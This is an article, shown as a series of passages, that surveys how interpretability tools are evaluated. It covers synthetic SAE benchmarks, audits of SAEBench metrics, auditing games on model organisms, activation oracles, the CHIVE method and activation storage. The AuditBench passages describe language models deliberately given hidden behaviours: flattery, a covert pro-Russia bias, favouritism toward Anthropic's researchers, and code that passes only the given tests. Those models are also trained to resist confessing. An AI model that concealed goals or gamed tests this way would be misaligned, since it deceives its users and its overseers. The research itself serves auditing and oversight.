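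They score the trained SAE against the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has found the right directions. It pairs each latent's direction wⱼ with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

MCC = (1/4096) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The F1 score measures whether the latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall R is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fires. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over all latents. MCC and F1 both have a maximum of 1. An SAE can have a high MCC and a low F1 if its latents have the right directions but fire too often.

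### Is SynthSAEBench a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction and adds together the directions of the active concepts. The benchmark's data is built to satisfy this hypothesis, so they argue that an SAE design that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

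None of the five SAE designs tested came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation using only the first part of their dictionary, did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method can read most of the information that the SAEs missed.

The results resemble what researchers have seen on real language models in several ways:

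- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, reconstruct activations well but have poor latents.
- SAE latents are worse detectors than supervised probes.
- Letting more latents fire at once raises recall and lowers precision.
- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally well.

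The synthetic data also helped explain the Matching Pursuit result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which forced the features to overlap more. Reconstruction got worse for the other designs but better for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors. On a real model, a researcher would have seen the better reconstruction and might have mistaken it for progress.

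The lower-bound argument works only if the synthetic data is at least as easy for an SAE as real activations are. It is easier in one important way, because every feature is a single direction, unlike the circles that language models use for days of the week. But it may be harder than the activations of large models because its features overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that they overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model with 2 billion parameters. Larger models have more dimensions, so by the same calculation, the overlap would be below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, even with 10 trillion features. An SAE design that struggles with overlap on SynthSAEBench might do better on a larger model.

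They acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. Their main ranking held when they varied these settings, which makes it more credible. The resemblance to real models is also reassuring, although it consists of patterns researchers already knew about.

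Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results show that current SAEs would fall short even if the linear representation hypothesis were true. But the results don't show that the hypothesis is true of language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training rather than in the hypothesis. In language models, the SAEs could be inadequate and the hypothesis could also be false.

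### Auditing the benchmark for real models

For SAEs trained on real language models, the standard set of tests is SAEBench, which has no ground truth to compare them with and so measures their quality indirectly:

- Sparse probing selects the k latents that best predict a property of a text, such as its language, and trains a probe on those alone. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one called sae-probes uses 113.
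- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for one attribute, such as profession, trained on texts where it always coincides with another, such as gender. It removes the N latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether this harms that profession's probe more than the others.
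- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one of the model's answers about a city, such as its country, without altering another, such as its language.
- The automated-interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires.

In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, published an audit of these metrics titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin repeated each metric on the same SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared some of the metrics with the true answers on SynthSAEBench.

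For the first check, Chanin ran each metric five times on one widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the score was therefore noise. From this variation, Chanin calculated the minimum reliable difference, which is how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
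|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

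If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 × s. For a 95% test with a known s, the threshold would be 1.96 times that. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the multiplier has to be larger, at 2.78:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose that SAE A scores 0.800 on sae-probes with 5 latents and SAE B scores 0.805. The standard deviation is 0.002, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. The gap is only 0.005, so a researcher should not conclude that B is better. Running the test three times on each SAE and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 2.3s, or 0.0045, and the same gap would then just pass. (Chanin gives 1.6s for three runs, but the audit's own formula yields 2.3s.)

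At TPP's usual setting, which removes 10 latents, the mean score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The formula then gives a threshold of about 0.039, which is larger than the mean score, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse than an average one.

### Scores that fall during training

The minimum reliable difference accounts only for noise from running the test. If B's lead over A exceeds it, B is probably the better of those two SAEs on that metric, but training both designs again with new seeds could reverse the result. A useful metric should also improve as an SAE trains. To check this, Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at regular intervals.

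Two metrics, TPP and SCR, failed because they sometimes fell as training improved the SAEs. TPP improved with training when it removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four when it removed 50 or more, and for two of them at its usual setting of 10. A researcher who relied on these scores could conclude that training had made the SAE worse.

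Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare versions that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each, and calculated 34 scores for every SAE, counting each setting of a metric separately. The aim was to find how much of the variation in each score came from the version rather than from the training seed or when the score was measured. In simulations with pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

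Only 7 of the 34 scores passed that threshold. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL's "disentangle" score and sae-probes with 1 and 5 latents. Even for these three, the version accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. With four versions and three seeds, chance alone would produce this result for about 13 of the 34, and Chanin does not treat it as separate evidence. Some scores may also have failed to separate the four versions because the versions were about equally good, and without ground truth there is no way to tell a real tie from an insensitive metric.

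Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure, ranking the four versions in the same order for every seed. But the Matching Pursuit results on synthetic data show that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse, so a precise measure can still mislead researchers.

### Checking the metrics against ground truth

To check whether the metrics reflect SAE quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of three tests. In sparse probing, for example, the question "Is this text in French?" became "Is feature 1,347 firing?" or "Are features 17 and 1,098 both firing?" Chanin then used rank correlation to compare how each metric ordered the SAEs with how MCC ordered them. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

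Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of question, for features that the SAEs had room to represent. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. On the single-feature questions, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its usual setting, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with SAE quality. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 latents but −0.64 when it removed 500, so at 500 better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and firing patterns. Even at SCR's usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. No such SAE exists for a language model, so only synthetic data could have exposed this fault.

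These correlations depend on how Chanin generated the data. On three variants of SynthSAEBench, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength, SCR's correlation at its usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are rough. Nobody knows which variant is closest to a real model, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that a metric works. The perfect SAE's low score is a stronger objection to SCR, because it doesn't depend on a correlation across a handful of SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric.

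The automated-interpretability score and RAVEL cannot be checked this way. The score requires text for a language model to describe, and RAVEL involves trying to change a model's answers about a city. Feature 1,347 is only a direction in space, with no associated text or model.

A partial substitute is to damage an SAE for a real model and see whether its score drops. Chanin shuffled an SAE's output directions, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. RAVEL's "disentangle" score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The automated-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when a latent fires. Both versions of sparse probing did not detect the damage either, for the same reason. SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin advises against, fell to almost zero.

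In a second test, Chanin replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the firing threshold so that about as many latents fired as before. The automated-interpretability score fell only to 0.694, so a score near 0.7 is not evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

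## Planted behaviours and naturally occurring ones

Synthetic activations can show whether an SAE finds the right directions, but not whether it would help someone discover that a language model flatters its users or covertly favours one country. To measure that, researchers need a language model with a behaviour they already know about, so they usually plant the behaviour themselves. Models with planted behaviours are called model organisms, and the models described earlier that hid a belief about their user's gender are examples.

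### How researchers plant a behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each one plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

They trained half of the models on transcripts of 6,000 conversations, from which Llama learned to write the assistant's side. In 3,000 of these, a Claude model played PRISM-4 and displayed the behaviour, and the other 3,000 were ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it, but Llama still adopted it when told that it was PRISM-4.

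Other researchers train models on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. To plant a bias towards Italian food, for example, they might mark an answer that recommends risotto as better than one that recommends curry. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) algorithm then makes the better answer more likely relative to the other.

After the first round of training, many of the AuditBench models readily confessed when asked, which a model with something to hide presumably would not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that had elicited confessions and trained the models to resist them. They trained some models only to imitate answers without the confessions. They gave others tougher training with KTO, an algorithm that also penalises the original confessions.

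In an auditing game, an auditor investigates a model organism and tries to identify its planted behaviour without being told what it is. Comparing the auditor's success rates with and without a tool measures how much the tool helps. In an early game, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. A person can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so recent studies use language-model agents, which can start fresh every time.

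### Tools that put activations into words

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active latents to make sense of. Two newer tools produce sentences instead.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first two question marks holds the place of one activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that place:

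h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take in vectors of any size, including the difference between two models' activations.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model was given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The predictions need no labels, so any text can supply more of them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

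The oracles could read activations from some model organisms, even though none were included in their training. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle did only slightly better than the earlier methods, scoring 59% compared with 52%.

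The secret words also guard against a false success. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. Its answers would then be no better than those of someone who had read the text. A secret word appears nowhere in the text, so the oracle has to get it from somewhere else.

The other tool is the natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together, one to turn an activation into a description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and needs no labels. It doesn't require the descriptions to be true, but they read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training.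 Agents with the tool also did better than those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

### AuditBench: having the evidence and missing the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues used their 56 models to compare 13 sets of tools. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A language-model judge, which can make mistakes, decided whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at every model with each set of tools.

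With nothing but the ability to chat with the model, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools did not look inside the model at all:

- Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format.
- User sampling has it write the user's next message.
- Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words.

These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. But when a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the agent, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. User sampling exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, for example, because that model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

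Interpretability tools helped on only some models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested activation oracles, SAEs, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predictions of the next token. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts and given the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models given the tougher training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The models trained on transcripts and given the tougher training were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

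Some of the tools found the right evidence, but the agents failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE found a strong clue, a latent for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible task.

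In other cases the agent barely used the tool, or the tool misled it. Agents that could call text completion didn't use it in two-thirds of their runs. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these. Their success rate with honesty steering was 22.3%, well below what they achieved by chatting.

A tool can therefore pass a test of its outputs without helping an investigation. Part of this gap may come from the agent, since Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow it. The differences between models are harder to attribute to the agent, because the same agent with the same tools did much better on some models than on others with the same behaviour. The way researchers plant a behaviour therefore seems to affect how well a tool appears to work.

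### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had already found one reason why planted behaviours can be easy to read. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

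The average difference revealed the planted behaviour. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into tokens such as "Culinary". When the researchers added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cake baking methods. An agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

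Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they computed the average difference between the trained and original models' activations, then reset the trained model's activations along that direction to the original model's values. All three models they tried then predicted the training documents worse, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better, which fits this explanation.

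Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. An interpretability tool tested on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore succeed by detecting a trace that a commercially trained model wouldn't have.

### The same behaviour, trained in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They built 61 organisms from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two open models with about a billion parameters each, and gave them harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military topics.

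Six of the seven training methods add the behaviour to a finished model, using transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh adds the behaviour to the preference data that OLMo's developers used in its original training, which is closer to how a model might learn a behaviour by accident.

A model that shows its behaviour more often is likely to be easier to interpret, whatever the training method. AuditBench did not control for this, so some of the differences between its models may reflect how strong their behaviours are. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the seventh method.

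They then read each organism with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how representations change between layers. The results still varied widely between training methods, and the method that gave the most readable model for one behaviour often didn't for another. The readability of the submarine behaviour also depended on the source of its training data. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the baking facts, the only case they could check, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the results.

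The seventh method was the most consistent; its organisms were the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The oracles identified the behaviour in about 11% of attempts on these organisms, compared with 41% across all the trained organisms.

Szablewski and colleagues also found that distillation is an easier way to make a behaviour hard to read. They took the answers of an organism built from one base model and trained a fresh copy of the other base model on them. The oracles identified the behaviour in only 16.3% of attempts on these students, and in 5.6% if the teacher had learned from preference pairs. This may be because researchers' training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, while a student learns only from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

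These models are very small, their behaviours are trivial, and the researchers could not make them behave the same in every respect. But the comparison still undermines a common kind of claim. If someone reports that a tool found the planted behaviour in organisms that all had the same training, we can't tell how much of the success came from the tool and how much from the training.

### Does mixing in other data help?

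Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without losing the behaviour. They mixed web texts with 40,000 documents containing false facts, and even one web text for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts, agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. One of the three models, however, also learned the false facts less well. The trace may therefore have been harder to read partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

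When Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, the benefit of mixing in unrelated data became much less clear. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of it made the oracles less accurate twice, more accurate twice, and made little difference in the other four. Mixed organisms did tend to be somewhat harder to read with the logit lens, which is closer to the methods Minder and colleagues used. The chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in for some organisms also turned out to contain many duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

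Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, advise against mixing in chat data by default. In their view, an organism should show the planted behaviour only when something triggers it, keep the original model's general abilities, and otherwise write and "think" like the original model. The planted behaviour alone is not enough. For example, two organisms from the Lottery study both stated the false baking facts 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other repeated itself.

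To test their advice, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis more often when the patient is a woman. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the biased model's step-by-step reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. For example, the chat data contained many formatted lists, and the share of the biased model's reasoning written as bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%.

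This doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues as directly as it might seem, because the medical organisms had almost no readable trace in their activations before any mixing, so mixing had nothing to remove. They had learned only to pick an answer, and in a quarter of their training questions the trigger was absent and the normal answer was correct. This training was very different from that of an organism trained on 40,000 documents about cake. It seems sensible to measure the trace first, mix in other data only if there is a trace, and then check whether the mixing has weakened the behaviour or changed the model's style.

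Wang and colleagues prefer two other remedies. One is to train on preference pairs, which damaged medical accuracy less than training on the biased answers directly. The other is to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the trained one, and q is the share of the training kept. In one model organism with an age bias, the bias was as strong as before at q = 0.8 but too weak to count as planted at q = 0.6 or below.

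They also found that damage can make an organism harder to interpret. Among 19 organisms from the Lottery study, the logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This is only a correlation, and among the medical organisms its direction depended on the bias. But it means making organisms more realistic won't necessarily make interpretability tools look worse.

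### Behaviours that nobody planted

A researcher chose and planted the behaviour in all of these organisms, a limitation that better training can't remove. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead look for odd behaviour in ordinary models and find its causes by editing the prompt. They call their method Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE).

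In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" suggest a range, and Gemma seemed to rely on them rather than on the arithmetic. When CHIVE replaced them with "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

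CHIVE finds and tests such cases in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each, it writes a yes-or-no question that can be answered from a single response, such as whether the response gets the range wrong.
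3. An agent tests possible causes with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After every edit, the model gives 30 new responses, and another language model answers the same yes-or-no question about each.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported cases go into the test.

The explanations can still be wrong, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out items that fall in between.

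The gap between the thresholds makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the difference in its rate between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/30), or about 13 percentage points. A change of 50 points would be almost four standard errors from zero. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing.

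The researchers then removed claims with vague mechanisms, effects they could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

### No gain from three tools

The test measures whether an interpretability tool helps an agent judge these claims. The agent sees the conversation and the claim, then gives a probability that the claim is true. It can also make up to five calls to one tool, which is either an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder, or an SAE with descriptions of its latents. Researchers had used all three successfully in auditing games.

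The table gives each agent's AUROC (0.5 is guessing) on the claims about Gemma.

| Agent | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3 8B, either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the agent could inspect, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. None of this produced a gain, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why the tools didn't help.

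The tools did influence the agents' answers. Each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus 4.8's answers, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Results differed between individual cases. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The agent expected the mistake to depend on the surrounding decompiler output, and gave a probability of 0.25 that Gemma would repeat it with the code on its own. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned only optimisation, which suggested that Gemma had memorised an association between the code and optimisation. The agent raised its probability to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

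In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent had been leaning slightly towards the right answer, but with these descriptions it concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

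The agent needed a link between a feature of the prompt and the behaviour. The tools' output usually described both but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common, but almost all the information in them was already apparent from the conversation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also trained models to judge such claims about themselves without any interpretability tool. Qwen3 8B learned to do this about as well as Opus 4.8. But Llama 3.1 8B did just as well as Qwen when trained on the same claims about Qwen. The training therefore seems to have taught Qwen how it tends to behave rather than given it access to its own internal states.

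### Why the tools helped in one test and not the other

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues attribute the contrast with the auditing games to where the answer is found. A planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. To find a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that the conversation never mentions. In the natural cases, the cause is already in the conversation, among hundreds of other words that the activations also represent. This explanation fits the traces that Minder and colleagues found, and would also account for why tools do worse when training leaves fewer traces.

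But the tests differ in the task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover what is unusual about a model. In CHIVE, the agent receives both the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to determine whether the two are connected. A tool might be good at drawing attention to something unexpected but bad at testing whether a possible cause is connected to a behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in fact recommend their autoencoder as a source of hypotheses.

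Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that hypotheses are easy to generate. They took four behaviours that the autoencoder had helped to explain, described each one without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The point is fair for behaviours that somebody has already noticed, although the test covered only four, and the people who described them knew the causes. An auditor who hasn't noticed a behaviour can't describe it to a model, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that interpretability tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or finding what someone has planted in a model.

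The agents in CHIVE were also limited to reading activations. Steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict, so CHIVE had to exclude both. This makes the test fair, but it leaves out the methods best suited to establishing a cause. It also leaves the highest possible score unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. If so, an agent that scores 0.81 from the conversation alone may have less room to improve than it seems.

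CHIVE also covers only behaviours whose cause can be found by editing the prompt, where interpretability tools are least necessary. Companies want these tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases. It is some evidence, since there is little reason to trust a tool on questions where nobody can check its answer if it can't explain a mistake about "max" and "min". But a suspicion that the model never expresses isn't in the conversation, so the activations might add information in those cases.

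The result means that success in an auditing game is not enough reason to expect a tool to explain naturally occurring behaviour. It doesn't establish that the tools failed because the behaviour was natural, since the task and the auditor also changed. Opus 4.8 reads conversations much better than Haiku 4.5, so it needs less help. Researchers could separate these explanations by running CHIVE on the AuditBench models, since editing a prompt and counting responses is just as easy when the behaviour is planted. If the tools helped there, the origin of the behaviour would matter. If they didn't, the more likely problem would be that they are poor at identifying the causes of any behaviour, planted or not.

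## Working from stored activations

Like the agents in CHIVE, many researchers read activations but never change them. They run a model once over a collection of texts, save some of its activations, and do the rest of their work from the saved file.

Researchers first have to decide which layers and tokens to save. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The paper's own methods read activations from four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, and average them over the tokens of the answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, each activation has 8,192 numbers, so four layers produce 32,768 numbers per answer. At two bytes per number, the activations for the paper's largest dataset, which has 1,634 answers, take up about 107 megabytes.

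With a file that small, trying another probe or another combination of layers takes little computation and no access to the model. By contrast, SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for contradictions among sampled answers, needs ten more runs of the model for every prompt. Stored activations also make comparisons between probes cleaner, since every probe gets the same vectors and a difference between two scores can't come from the model writing different answers.

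Activations averaged over tokens are enough for a probe that classifies a whole answer. SAEs describe individual tokens, so they need a separate activation for each one, which makes the files much larger.

### The cost of storage

An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. At two bytes each, one billion tokens take

10⁹ × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 7.2 terabytes

for a single layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained a large public collection of SAEs at Google DeepMind and stored 16 times as much for one place in one layer of this model, because they used 8 billion tokens and four bytes per number. That comes to about 115 terabytes. They saved activations at three places in every layer, and for Gemma 2 2B and 9B together this took about 19 petabytes, or 19,000 terabytes.

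Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because they expected to reuse them many times to retrain SAEs with different settings. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

The disks also have to be fast. In one of their setups, an SAE processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. For Gemma 2 9B, that means reading 59 megabytes per batch, or about 1.3 gigabytes per second. To reduce the load, they let several training jobs share one data server. Jobs that ran at different speeds then didn't always receive the same data in the same order, so the training runs weren't exactly comparable even though the stored activations were fixed.

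*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, generated activations during training instead of storing them. It reports that an activation takes about 8,000 bytes per token, compared with 2 for the text. The language model filled a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever half of it was used up. This makes sense when disk space is short, or when researchers already know which settings they want and need each activation only once.

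### Software for reading and editing

To change an activation during a run, researchers usually use a hook, a function that the software calls when the network reaches a chosen point. A hook can copy the activation there or alter it before the next layer receives it. PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, supports hooks, but researchers have to write and attach one for each point they want to access. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda and Bloom released in 2022, rebuilds open models with these access points already in place. It can return all the activations from a run or edit them during the run.

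NNsight works on the original model and lets researchers write edits as if writing ordinary PyTorch code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one layer to 10 reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie". This edit takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

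Adding "remote=True" to the NNsight code sends the same experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns the values the researcher marked for saving. This matters most for large models, since one with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. More capable open models were available, so they suspect that researchers avoided them partly because of the hardware and engineering required.

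| Option | What it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saved file | Any analysis of the saved vectors, but no edits and no new text | Disk space |
| PyTorch hooks | Reading and editing during a run | The model on local hardware, and code for each access point |
| TransformerLens | Reading and editing at ready-made access points | Local hardware, and a model the library supports |
| NNsight with NDIF | Reading and editing during a run on a remote model | A model that NDIF hosts |

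### Readable directions that do nothing

A direction that predicts a behaviour in stored activations may have no influence on it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, then steered the models along the probes' directions. The steering corrected no hallucinations in any model. The paper tested only one kind of steering, so the models might still use the information in some other way, but even this limited result could not have been obtained from stored activations alone.

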